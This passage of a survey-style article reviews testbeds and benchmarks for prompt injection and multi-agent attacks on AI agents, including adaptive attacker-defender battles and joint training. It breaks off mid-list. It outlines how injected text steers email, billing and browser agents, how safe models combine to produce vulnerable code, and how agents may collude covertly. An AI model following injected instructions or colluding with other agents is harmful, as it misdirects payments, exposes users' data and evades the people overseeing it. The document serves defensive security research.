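# The lack of testbeds for multi-agent attacks on AI-integrated systems

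## What does it mean for attacks on AI systems to be interdependent?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, memory and messages. For example, an agent can open a mailbox, find an invoice, check it against the order and pay it. The code around the model, called the harness, supplies its prompts, gives it tools and stores what it will need later. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines the whole system in nearly the same way, as at least one generative model plus software that lets it take a range of discretionary actions. According to the notice, one such system may contain several sub-agents.

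An AI-integrated system is any software system in which one or more AI models read inputs, make decisions or take actions. Examples range from a payroll program with one model that flags odd claims to a company network where three AI agents handle mail, payments and security. Security researchers have mostly tested such systems by sending prepared attacks to one target and counting the successes. These tests are useful, but they leave out how real attackers and defenders react to each other and how the software between them may spread the effects of an attack. Few environments let researchers study all of these interactions together.

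The most important attack here is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI model reads, so that the model follows them. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, give the example of an online PDF whose hidden text causes an email assistant to delete its user's messages. The attacker needs no password or direct access to the assistant. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Engineers fixed a similar problem in databases by enforcing that separation. David C doubts that anyone can do the same for language models,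 and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning programs that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks. If that is right, the damage an injection can do depends largely on what the agent has permission to do.

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. This rate depends on what counts as success. Kurakin and colleagues count a success only when the model calls one particular tool with almost exactly the arguments the attacker chose; a looser test might count any step toward the attacker's goal. The attacker's overall chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so an attack that works 2% of the time per message succeeds at least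 once about 64% of the time when the attacker sends fifty messages.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They liken a common mistake in the field to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in that area, where a 60% success rate in one benchmark may count quite different events from a 60% rate in another.

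A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, held constant so that results from different systems can be compared. A testbed is a controlled environment in which researchers can run and repeat experiments and, most importantly, change the conditions. A benchmark may come with a testbed, but a testbed need not produce a score. A cyber range is a testbed that reproduces a computer network for practising attack and defence. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes simulated versions of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet with its own web pages and email, where staff can train and companies can test products safely and legally. Because ranges are often used to train people, a range may have a very realistic network but no AI agents.

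### One company, attacked four ways

A hypothetical wholesaler runs three AI agents. An email assistant reads incoming mail, answers routine questions and updates the supplier records. A billing agent reads those records and pays invoices. A security agent monitors the logs of both, and can block a sender, quarantine a message or suspend another agent. A fraudster has set up an attacking agent outside the company to divert a supplier's payment to the fraudster's account.

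The simplest test is a fixed attack on a fixed target. A tester writes 200 fraudulent emails, sends each one once to the email assistant, and finds that four of them lead it to make a false change to a supplier record, an attack success rate of 2%. The test takes little effort to repeat, so the tester can quickly check whether next month's version of the assistant does worse. But the tester wrote all 200 emails before seeing how this assistant responds.

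An adaptive attacker bases each new attempt on how the target responded to earlier ones. The attacking agent sends an email, gets a refusal, tries something else, gets a partial answer, and by the thirtieth attempt has a message that works nearly every time. The email assistant is the same one that passed the first test, and the 2% result from that test did not reveal this weakness.

Real measurements show gaps this wide between fixed and adaptive attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. They also report that the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) raised success rates against twelve defences from nearly 0% to over 90%. *AutoDojo* (2026), which covers ten defences and five target models, reports that fixed tests often overestimate how well a defence works. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection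 Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. That paper tested fixed attacks on 420 cases and adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable ones, so the choice of cases may explain some of the gap.

The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on both the attacker and the target, so it goes out of date when either side gets a new model. Kurakin and colleagues report that every target model they tried, including versions of Gemini with its external protections switched off, resisted attacks much less well when the attacking model was more capable.

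When the security agent is switched on, attacker and defender both adapt. Repeated emails about one supplier's bank details form a pattern, and after the sixth, the security agent blocks the sender and has the email assistant hold all such requests for a human. A test with an adaptive attacker and a frozen target would have missed this response and overstated the danger, because the attacker never reaches the thirtieth attempt. David C argues that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal it early.

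The attacking agent then adapts too. It either spaces out its emails so that they no longer look like a series, or exploits the new rule by raising so many false alarms that genuine invoices pile up in the queue and the staff turn the rule off. The test with the frozen target would have missed either response, and this time it would have understated the danger. An email's effect on Thursday depends on what both sides did on Monday, so replaying Monday's emails without an adapting attacker may be a poor guide to Thursday.

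The company consists of three agents that read one another's output, though so far we have treated it as one target with one defender. Suppose a single email tricks the assistant into writing a false account number into the supplier record. The billing agent reads the record and pays that account, though it received nothing from outside and had permission for every step. The security agent deletes the email, but the record still holds the false number, so next month's payment also goes to the wrong account. Meanwhile, the compromised assistant may send messages that steer the other agents, which effectively makes it part of the attack. And if the security agent suspends the billing agent over its strange payments, the company's own defence stops it from paying anyone. A test with one attacker and one defender would miss all of this, however well both adapt, because it contains nothing for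 the compromise to spread to and fixes in advance who is attacking whom.

The wholesaler is hypothetical, but the parts of the example come from the literature. Yang and colleagues trace a published attack in which outside content enters a system, trusted agents relay it, and an agent with privileged tools acts on it, while each step looks valid on its own. They also point out that stopping the spread does not repair memory or shared files that the content has already reached. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) observes that the effective attacker may be a growing coalition of agents, in which one corrupted agent draws in others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory can affect an unrelated session weeks later. None of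 the benchmarks in that survey tests for attacks that build up across sessions.

Attack dynamics are interdependent when the actions of attackers, defenders and targets each change what the others do next. Examples include an attacker and a defender that adapt to each other, and a compromise that spreads among several agents whose roles can change. An adaptive attacker facing a frozen target doesn't meet this definition, because the target's answers shape the attack but nothing the attacker does changes how the target will respond next time.

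### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that a system can lack it even when every part has it: "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." Similarly, parts that are each light enough to carry can make a whole that is too heavy. On this account, a company can't conclude that it is safe because its email assistant, billing agent and security agent each passed a separate test.

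The claim is only that some combinations of safe agents are unsafe, which is enough to rule out the shortcut. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it when their capabilities combine. The smallest example needs only three capabilities and one rule that requires several of them jointly. The wholesaler fits this pattern. Its email assistant can let an outsider's words into the supplier record but cannot pay anyone, and its billing agent can pay but reads nothing from outside. Together, they let an outsider direct payments. The proof applies where capabilities combine in this way, with each one necessary, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real systems.

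Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues in which an adversary split the task of producing vulnerable code between Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but strict, and a weaker Llama 2 model with its safeguards broken. The combination succeeded 43% of the time, while either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. The models were "safe" on their own for different reasons, since Claude 3 Opus mostly refused the task and Llama 2 mostly lacked the ability to do it, and the adversary had to understand this difference to combine them.

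Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, made a cleaner comparison because they varied only the arrangement of agents and kept the model and tasks the same. A single agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 10% of 100 harmful browser tasks. A group completed 31%, with an orchestrator that planned and handed out work to four specialists, each able to perform one sort of browser action. The single agent refused 75% of the tasks at the planning stage and the group only 45%, which may be why the group completed more. A specialist told to click a button also sees little to refuse. But the completion rate fell to 3% when the orchestrator had a single executor and took back control after every action.

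The results in their other two settings were less clear. On code-writing tasks, the lone agent completed 9.4% of the harmful requests, and every orchestrator-led group completed more, between 14.4% and 25.6%. On desktop tasks, the groups completed between 2.3% and 9.1%, against 4.5% for the lone agent, but with 44 tasks that range is only one to four successes. The agents also failed almost all of the harmless desktop tasks, so the low figures may reflect incompetence as much as caution. Hagag and colleagues found that groups were more vulnerable than lone agents in most configurations, and that no design was safer in every setting. Their attacker was a malicious user with a fixed list of requests, so the experiment isolates the effect of how the agents are arranged and doesn't test an attacker who adapts.

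Schroeder de Witt and colleagues allow that a multi-agent system might be more robust than a single agent if its members can be made to compensate for one another's faults. Testing single agents is also still useful, because an email assistant that resists more injections gives an attacker fewer ways in, whatever else the company connects to it. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also argue that analysing agents in isolation cannot predict behaviours such as covert collusion, and that these may look like ordinary cooperation even to an observer who sees every message. These claims are harder to assess, since the paper sets out to describe threats that are not yet widely observed in practice.

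There is also a mistake to avoid in the other direction, which is to see a failure in a group and blame the group. In January 2026 NIST asked the public which threats to multi-agent systems are distinct from those to single agents, and the answer takes more than a list of incidents. Yang and colleagues separate four roles that interaction can play:

- The failure is inherited if it would happen anyway. An email assistant that deletes its user's mail after reading a hidden instruction needs no colleagues to do it.
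- Interaction amplifies a failure if it makes it likelier, wider, longer-lasting or more harmful, as when one agent's false belief reaches ten others.
- Composition induces a failure that appears only when agents or steps combine, like the payment that an outsider directs through the supplier record.
- Some failures are structurally multi-agent, because the property at stake exists only between agents. Collusion is one, and a rigged vote is another.

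For the first three, an experimenter can cut the link between the agents, run the attack again and see whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. Testing for collusion requires keeping the agents connected and varying how they relate. Of the 21 evaluations Yang and colleagues found that dealt with inherited or amplified failures, only six compared the group with a single agent.

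## Which existing test environments come close?

A full testbed for the wholesaler would need to combine an attacker and a defender that react to each other, several agents that can mislead one another, and invoices that still need paying in the meantime. Many environments have some of these features, and seven properties are enough to tell the environments apart.

The attacker may adapt to the target's responses, and the defender to the attacker's moves. The target may contain one AI agent or several. A compromise may spread from one agent or machine to another. Roles may change, with a target becoming an attacker or the reverse. Tools are real if they operate working software, such as a browser or a file system, rather than a stand-in written for the test. Finally, ordinary work continues if the agents still have legitimate tasks during the attack and the test records whether they finish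 them, since otherwise a defence can get a perfect score by shutting everything down.

### One agent under attack

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) describes AgentDojo as the most widely used framework for testing prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places a single agent in four simulated settings (an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools for reading and changing data. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and the material it has to read includes the attacker's text. Pairing 97 ordinary tasks with the attacker's goals produced 629 test cases.

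After each run, a short program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report the attack success rate and the share of tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

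Attackers in AgentDojo can't adapt during a run, because an attack is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to plant before the agent begins. Debenedetti and colleagues use the word "adaptive", but they mean trying several prepared attacks on each case and counting a success if any of them works. This gives the attacker more attempts but doesn't let it learn from the failed ones. They also intended other researchers to add stronger attacks, and the environment is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 combinations of tasks. It also describes a useful control, in which AgentDojo gives the agent the attacker's task as if its own user had asked for it. Without this control, an agent that is too incompetent to send a stolen file would look secure.

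*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to simulating a real attacker. It provides a layer that researchers can wrap around existing tests of web browsing and customer service. The researcher specifies which part of the agent's surroundings is hostile (the customer, say, or the product catalogue), which attack to use, and what counts as success. The attack can be a fixed piece of text, or a language model can generate each injection based on the conversation so far.

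Which model was safer depended on which part of the environment was hostile. Attacks by a malicious airline customer succeeded 2.7% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, and 29.3% of the time against GPT-4o. When the threat was a poisoned catalogue in an online shop, Claude did slightly worse than GPT-4o, at 39.1% compared with 34.8%.

Boisvert and colleagues also ran two attacks on the shop at once, with a customer seeking an unauthorised refund and a catalogue designed to extract personal data. Success against GPT-4o rose to 70.8%, counting only trials in which both attacks had a chance to run. The refund attack did poorly alone and seemed to depend on the data leak, so one attacker may have helped the other. This is about as close as the single-agent suites come to testing interaction between attackers, but the two were not coordinating.

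The defenders in DoomArena are guard models that watch the agent and abort its task when they detect an attack. They do not change from one attempt to the next. On a copy of Reddit, a GPT-4o guard cut the success rate of malicious banner adverts against a GPT-4o agent from 80.7% to zero. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finished under attack from 11.4% to zero, because every detection ended the task. The attacker could no longer steal anything but could still stop the agent from working by buying an advert. The defence would have looked completely successful if only the attack success rate had been reported.

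Holding the attacker's side fixed makes defenders easier to compare. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI operators of safety-critical control rooms, replays the same recorded attack sessions against every defender, so any difference in performance must come from the defender. However, some of the sessions came from attacks on one particular "seed" defender, so the collection may be skewed toward that defender's weaknesses. Replay also can't show how badly a defender would do against an attacker who had studied it. The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) instead lets the attacker learn over many rounds, but the defender receives each message in a fresh session and so can't notice a pattern.

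### Groups of agents under attack

Three recent benchmarks test attacks on systems made up of several agents. The simplest, *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), revises AgentDojo's tasks, drops the ones that never succeeded, and splits the work between two agents. A planner breaks the user's request into steps, and an executor carries them out with simulated tools. The attacker can corrupt the user's request, the messages between the two agents, or either agent's standing instructions.

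With small GPT-5 models in both roles, attacks aimed at a harmful action succeeded 82% of the time when they reached the planner at the start, compared with 61% when they reached the executor at the start. Dong and colleagues suggest that a misled planner passes its mistake on to every later step, while a misled executor usually spoils only its own step. A compromise therefore spreads in PEAR, though only between two agents. However, two of the three attack routes assume that the attacker already has access to the inside of the system. This makes PEAR more useful for measuring the damage from a corrupted message between agents than for studying how an outsider could corrupt one.

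The attacks in PEAR are fixed. Dong and colleagues had a language model draft the attack tasks and then revised them by hand. They did not test any defences. The agents also have ordinary tasks while under attack, but the paper reports how well they complete those tasks only for runs without an attack.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has more agents and more kinds of attack. It has five teams of four agents, one team each for news, education, finance, healthcare and law. The legal team, for example, has one agent each for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The teams are tested on 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks, all with synthetic tools. Three of the six attack types come from outside the team, through the user's request or material the agents read. In the other three, one or more agents are malicious from the start because the experimenters altered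 their instructions to make them talk nonsense, contradict each other or collude.

The simplest attacks in TAMAS succeeded most often. Adding a false claim of authority to the user's request worked 82% of the time in one arrangement of agents, while colluding agents succeeded only 2% to 16% of the time. Collusion could still be a serious threat. Kavathekar and colleagues note that attempts often counted as failures because only one of the two colluders did its part. Colluders that could regroup over many attempts might do much better, but TAMAS can't test this because nothing carries over from one case to the next.

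TAMAS also shows how a sensible-looking score can hide the thing we want to know. Its overall robustness score combines safety under attack with the share of harmless tasks that the team completes when nobody is attacking. The published figures match the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either part is low:

robustness = 2 × safety × usefulness ÷ (safety + usefulness)

GPT-4 in one arrangement had a safety score of 35.36 and completed 69% of harmless tasks, for a combined score of 46.76. The two parts come from different runs, so a team that works well when nobody is attacking it but stops working whenever somebody does would lose no points for stopping.

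*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) does measure how systems perform tasks under attack. It brings six existing multi-agent systems into one framework and pairs tasks in mathematics, coding, science and medicine with 28 attacks, for 1,356 cases. The attacks compromise one agent or its messages, and the benchmark tests whether the damage reaches the system's final answer. Before the test, a program refined the attacks by generating variants, trying them on the systems, and keeping those that a language model judged most harmful and least conspicuous. This refinement aimed at average success across the systems, and the attacker cannot adapt to the particular system it faces during the test.

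To measure spread, An and colleagues make each agent in turn the malicious one. If *L* is an agent's distance from the final answer, in steps along the chain of messages, and *ASR* is the attack success rate when that agent is malicious, then the index is

PVI = Σ *L*ᵢ × *ASR*ᵢ ÷ Σ *L*ᵢ

where each sum runs over all the agents. This is a weighted average in which attacks from far away count for more, so a high value means that distance offers little protection. The index looks only at the two ends of the chain, however. It can't distinguish an attack that corrupted five agents on its way from one that slipped past four of them unnoticed.

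The results are hard to interpret without the measure of ordinary work. A system called CAMEL had no successful hijackings on medical questions when it ran on GPT-4o-mini, but it answered only 7% of those questions correctly without an attack, so it may have been too incapable to follow the attacker's instructions. One defence, AGrail, cut hijackings of the coding system MetaGPT from 79% to 12%, but it also cut the share of coding tasks that MetaGPT completed without an attack from 58% to 7%. Another defence, which repeats the user's task to the agents, stopped every attempt to disrupt MetaGPT's work but raised the success rate of data theft from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues think the repetition backfired because the data theft attacks hide their goal inside the legitimate task.

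Unlike these three, a fourth environment, MASK, lets the attacker learn as it goes. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) describes it as a simulated society of a hundred agents, with 32 tools from a public catalogue of web services. In each round, one language model writes a difficult scenario for one or more of the agents, which work on it together or compete. Other models then judge how safely each agent behaved, and the scenario-writer can use the verdicts to write a harder scenario next time.

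Learning from the past didn't always help the scenario-writer. When DeepSeek R1 wrote scenarios for agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no history to draw on, 47% of the scenarios led at least one agent to behave unsafely. This fell to 27% when the writer had a list of past scenarios and scores, but rose to 66% when it was also told to imitate its successes and avoid its failures. An adaptive attacker that learns poorly can therefore understate the danger, just as a fixed attack can. MASK also differs from the wholesaler's problem in that its "attacker" writes the situation the agents face but never takes part in it.

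### Simulated networks and cyber ranges

Network security researchers have for years used simulators in which attackers and defenders take turns. These simulators are mostly used for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) name several, including CybORG and CyberBattleSim. They study in detail the second CAGE challenge, which runs on CybORG and is part of a series of public competitions in automated network defence.

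Competitors submitted a defender for a small simulated network. At each step, the defender takes one action, such as examining a machine, planting a decoy service, removing an intruder or restoring a machine to a clean state, and then the attacker takes one. The defender loses points for every machine that the attacker fully controls. It also loses points for each restoration, because restoring a machine interrupts whatever it was doing, and the score reflects ordinary work only through this penalty.

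The defender reacts to what it sees, and a break-in can spread from machine to machine. But the attackers follow fixed rules. One does nothing, one knows the network's layout and heads straight for its goal, and one has to explore. Claypoole and colleagues compared the first- and third-place defenders. The winner mostly tried to remove intruders, while the other relied on decoys. The attackers behaved much the same against both, so the influence ran mostly from attacker to defender.

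A fixed opponent may also fail to exploit a defender's bad habits. About 56% of the winning defender's actions were attempts to remove an intruder, and by the published figures fewer than one in 200 of those attempts found an intruder it could remove. A defender can evidently win this contest even when most of its actions achieve nothing. An attacker that noticed this pattern might have exploited it, though we can't tell from this experiment. The attackers also wasted moves, with 40% to 45% of their attempts to gain higher privileges aimed at machines where they already had them.

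Later CAGE challenges changed the set-up, and the third required several defenders, working without central control, to protect a group of drones. But the agents in these simulators choose from short lists of abstract actions. They have no mailboxes to read and cannot be persuaded by text, so prompt injection cannot occur there.

Cyber ranges replace the abstract moves with working machines, and language models have started to appear in them as both attackers and defenders. MHBench, for example, provides emulated networks in which a language-model attacker has to move across many computers. *COHORT* (2026) cites language-model defenders that have run in simulators and ranges, including one that writes firewall rules in response to alerts. In such ranges, the AI agents attack or defend what is usually a conventional network, whereas in the wholesaler's case the agents are also targets.

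Han's testbed attacks real agent programs. It pairs three of them with five models, attacks each of the 15 combinations through the channel that agents use to send each other tasks, and records everything that passes between the agent and its model. The recording lets Han separate attacks that the model refused from attacks that the model complied with but the surrounding software blocked. A single success rate would not distinguish between them. Although the attack arrives through a channel built for cooperation between agents, the testbed attacks only one agent at a time.

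### What the comparison supports

The table describes seven of these environments as their designers built and ran them. Researchers could extend several of them, and AgentDojo and DoomArena are designed to be extended.

| Environment | Attacker adapts | Defender adapts | Several AI agents in the target | Compromise can spread | Roles can change | Real tools | Ordinary work continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
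| AgentDojo | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| DoomArena | In some attacks | No | No | No | No | Partly: real browser, copied websites | Yes |
| PEAR | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Scored only without attack |
| TAMAS | No | No | Yes | Yes, but not scored | No | No | Scored only without attack |
| ACIArena | Only before the test | No | Yes | Yes | No | Scores final answers | Yes |
| MASK | Between scenarios | No | Yes | Possible, but not scored | No | From a public catalogue | Not scored |
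| CybORG, CAGE 2 | By fixed rules | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Only as a penalty |

Some testbeds for multi-agent attacks exist, since four of the seven environments put several AI agents in the target, but none of these four also has a defender that adapts. The only environment with such a defender has no AI agents in its target, and none of the seven has an attacker and a defender that learn from each other. None lets agents change roles either. An agent in ACIArena or PEAR may pass on a bad instruction, but the experimenter decides beforehand where the attack starts, and the scoring never treats a corrupted agent as a new attacker.

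A wider review, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), examined 11 security benchmarks for AI agents. All except TAMAS target single agents. Of the 22 experimental studies in the review, 16 used single agents and only seven tested a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks come from those studies, so the two counts overlap. Some of the single-agent benchmarks are strong in areas where the environments in the table are weak. AgentLAB has adaptive attacks that unfold over long interactions, and MCPTox uses 353 authentic tools on 45 live servers.

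Baek and colleagues included only studies that had released code, data or something similar. They warn that their counts describe this sample and do not prove that research is absent elsewhere. The warning is justified, because their 11 benchmarks do not include PEAR or ACIArena, which both have several agents in the target. PEAR, TAMAS and ACIArena each claim, in slightly different words, to be the first benchmark of their kind, which suggests that researchers in this area easily miss one another's work.

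The table and the review together cover 16 environments, and none has all seven properties. Ten of the review's 11 have only one agent in the target, TAMAS fails because neither side adapts, and the other five in the table each lack at least two properties. None of them can currently run the wholesaler scenario from start to finish, with both sides learning and the invoices still going out. This is fairly strong evidence that no platform with all seven exists, though there could be one outside these 16, particularly since new ones appear every few months.

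## What happens when attacker and defender adapt to each other?

In a few experiments, at least one side adapts. The two most detailed, both from 2026, suit different questions. Jain and colleagues ran hundreds of short battles between language models, which makes it possible to measure what an attacker gains from learning. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) put an attacking agent and a defending agent in the same computer network for hours at a time. It included only a handful of these runs, but in one of them the defender's own precautions exposed a password to the attacker.

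### What an attacker gains from learning

Jain and colleagues wrote 21 scenarios, each with a job for the defending model, a piece of input the attacker controls, and a program that checks whether the attack worked. In one scenario, the defender decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes the rebuttal for a paper whose scores are too low. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context, and the attacker tries to make the assistant reveal it.

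A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends as soon as the attacker succeeds. The attacker can see its earlier messages, the defender's replies and the checker's feedback. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, as if an outsider kept opening new sessions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since overtaken by newer models, each played both roles. There were five battles for each combination of scenario, attacker and defender, or 945 in total.

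In the first round, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. By round 15, they had succeeded 7.9% of the time against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The combined rate was 3.7% by round 3, 9.0% by round 10 and 11.4% by round 15. It was still rising when the battles ended, so it might have gone higher with more rounds.

Some of this rise comes from having more attempts. The attackers won three of the 945 first rounds. If every later round had given them the same independent chance of success, they would have won about 4.7% of battles by round fifteen, less than half the share they actually won. But three successes are too few for a reliable estimate, and a direct test is better.

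For that test, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the same 15 attempts but hid their earlier messages and the defender's replies. On three scenarios, attackers with this history won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers without it won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, but leaving them out changes little. Attackers without the history may send nearly the same message 15 times, so the test doesn't show whether the others won by learning about the defender or just by not repeating themselves. An attacker needs its history for both.

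Not every attacker made good use of the history. With it, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won two of 18. Opus also outperformed GPT-5.4 in the main experiment, where Opus won 16.8% of the battles in which it attacked, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. Low scores may partly reflect refusals, since models trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks. The three attackers also found different successful messages. Together they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best attacker found alone, but they fought three times as many battles.

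The averages don't show how much the results differed between scenarios. In a larger follow-up with 60 battles per defender, Opus gave away the stored password 30 times, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. In the conference paper scenario, Gemini accepted forged scores 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. The safest of these models for a company would therefore depend on the task.

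Attackers that learn don't always get round a defence. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the main part of their input over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, Opus's success rate as an attacker fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Its successes with the conference paper fell from 13 in 45 to none. Because Opus had 15 rounds to find a way past the new paragraph, this result is better evidence that the paragraph works there than a fixed test could give. The paragraph did not reduce leaks of the stored password, which leaked 18 times in 45 with or without it.

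The harness, meaning the code around the model, also affects how often attacks succeed. In a separate competition, Jain and colleagues gave every team the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and let the teams write the harness. Excluding two defences that often crashed, the attack success rate ranged from 8.5% against the best team's defence to 32.2% against the worst. Most teams didn't stop attacks by refusing everything, since the median team passed 96.6% of a separate set of harmless tasks at the first attempt. A finding that GPT-5.4 resists an attack therefore applies to the model in a particular harness, and might not hold in another.

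All of these figures depend on the checker. Jain and colleagues rescored the results with a broader check that searches the whole output for protected text, including refusals and quotations, and the number of successes in the main experiment rose from 108 to 152. In one scenario, it rose from 0 to 24 out of 45. Some of the extra cases only repeat text that the attacker had supplied, so the broader check isn't simply more accurate. Rescoring also can't show how the battles would have gone with the broader check running live, because the checker's feedback shaped the attackers' next messages and decided when each battle stopped.

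Replaying an attack tests how much it depends on its target. Jain and colleagues took the messages from 62 successful battles and sent each sequence again, three times to each of the three models. A sequence worked in 67.2% of trials against the model it had originally beaten and in 11.8% against the other two. The sequences failed against their original targets about a third of the time, presumably because a language model can answer the same message differently each time.

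The transfer was also lopsided. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. If a company records attacks on its current model and replays them against a replacement, the success rate might drop sharply even if the replacement is no safer. Jain and colleagues replayed only attacks that had already worked once, so the 67.2% doesn't measure how often failed attacks might succeed on a second try.

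### When the defender remembers too

Jain and colleagues ran another 216 battles in which Opus always attacked and some defenders kept the whole conversation. In some battles they told Opus that the defender starts afresh each round, and in others that it remembers earlier rounds. This description was wrong in half of the battles.

| | Attacker expects a fresh defender | Attacker expects a defender that remembers |
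|---|---|---|
| Defender starts afresh | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 2 of 54 (3.7%) |
| Defender remembers | 17 of 54 (31.5%) | 8 of 54 (14.8%) |

When the attacker's instructions stayed the same, memory cut the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. These battles meet the definition of interdependence on a small scale, because the defender's replies shape the next attack and the earlier attacks remain visible when the defender writes its next reply.

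But nearly all of the improvement came from one of the three scenarios. When the defender's job was to list the tasks agreed in a meeting, the number of successful attacks fell from 13 out of 18 to one. It fell only from 13 to 11 when the attacker tried to extract the stored password, and stayed at five in the conference paper scenario. Memory may help most when repeated attempts look suspicious together, though three scenarios are too few to establish this.

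Oddly, the attacker succeeded less often against a defender with memory when given the right description (14.8%) than when given the wrong one (31.5%). The instructions for a long conversation seem to have made the attacker worse in general, since with them it succeeded only 3.7% of the time against a defender with no memory. The fall from 57.4% to 14.8% therefore can't all be attributed to the defender's memory.

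None of these defenders had tools, so a hijacked assistant might write that it had unlocked a door or approved an expense, but it couldn't actually do so. In the meeting scenario, an attack counts as a success if a forbidden account number appears in any task, even one to investigate the suspicious transfer. The battles are good evidence that learning and memory change what a model writes, but not of how much they would change the damage to a working system.

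### Training the two sides together

Researchers had let both sides learn before these battles. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) added a trainable defender to CyberBattleSim, a network simulator in which originally only the attacker could learn. On a simulated network of ten machines, the defender could reset a machine, block or allow traffic, and stop or start services. It lost as many points as the attacker gained, and it received a large penalty if less than 60% of the network stayed available.

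When Kunz and colleagues first trained an attacker and a defender together, the attacker scored 6 points, while one that chose its moves at random scored about 61. Early in training, the defender kept shutting down too much of the network, which ended the game and sent the attacker back to the start, so the attacker never learned what to do deeper in the network. By the time the defender had learned to avoid the penalty for these shutdowns, the attacker was too far behind to catch up. Kunz and colleagues then let the game continue after such a shutdown, and the attacker's score against its training partner rose from 6 to 96. A tester who saw only the score of 6 might have mistaken the attacker's poor training for a strong defense.

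Training the defender jointly with a learning attacker seemed to help the defender, though not conclusively. An attacker trained on its own scored 321 on an undefended network, 127 against a defender trained against random attacks, and 99 against a jointly trained defender. The margins of error on the last two scores overlap. The defender could also see exactly which machines the attacker had taken over, which real defenders can't do.

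Kunz and colleagues also noticed that agents became over-specialised. A defender trained against one type of attacker did well against that type but badly against another. More varied training may help. *Towards Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (2024) reports that defenders trained against several types of attacker did better on average. The defenders in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trained in a simulator with varied attackers, entry points and network layouts before facing an automated attacker in a working cyber range.

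Researchers now train language models against each other in much the same way, and *ACEA* (2026) lists five such methods. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), each round trains the attacker twice and then the defender once. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and gets a reward whenever one works. The defender then learns to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it gave. It also trains on harmless requests so it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

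*CoDeL* (2026), which applies joint training to prompt injection, includes a helpful comparison of what happens when one side stops learning:

- When both sides learned, the attack success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds.
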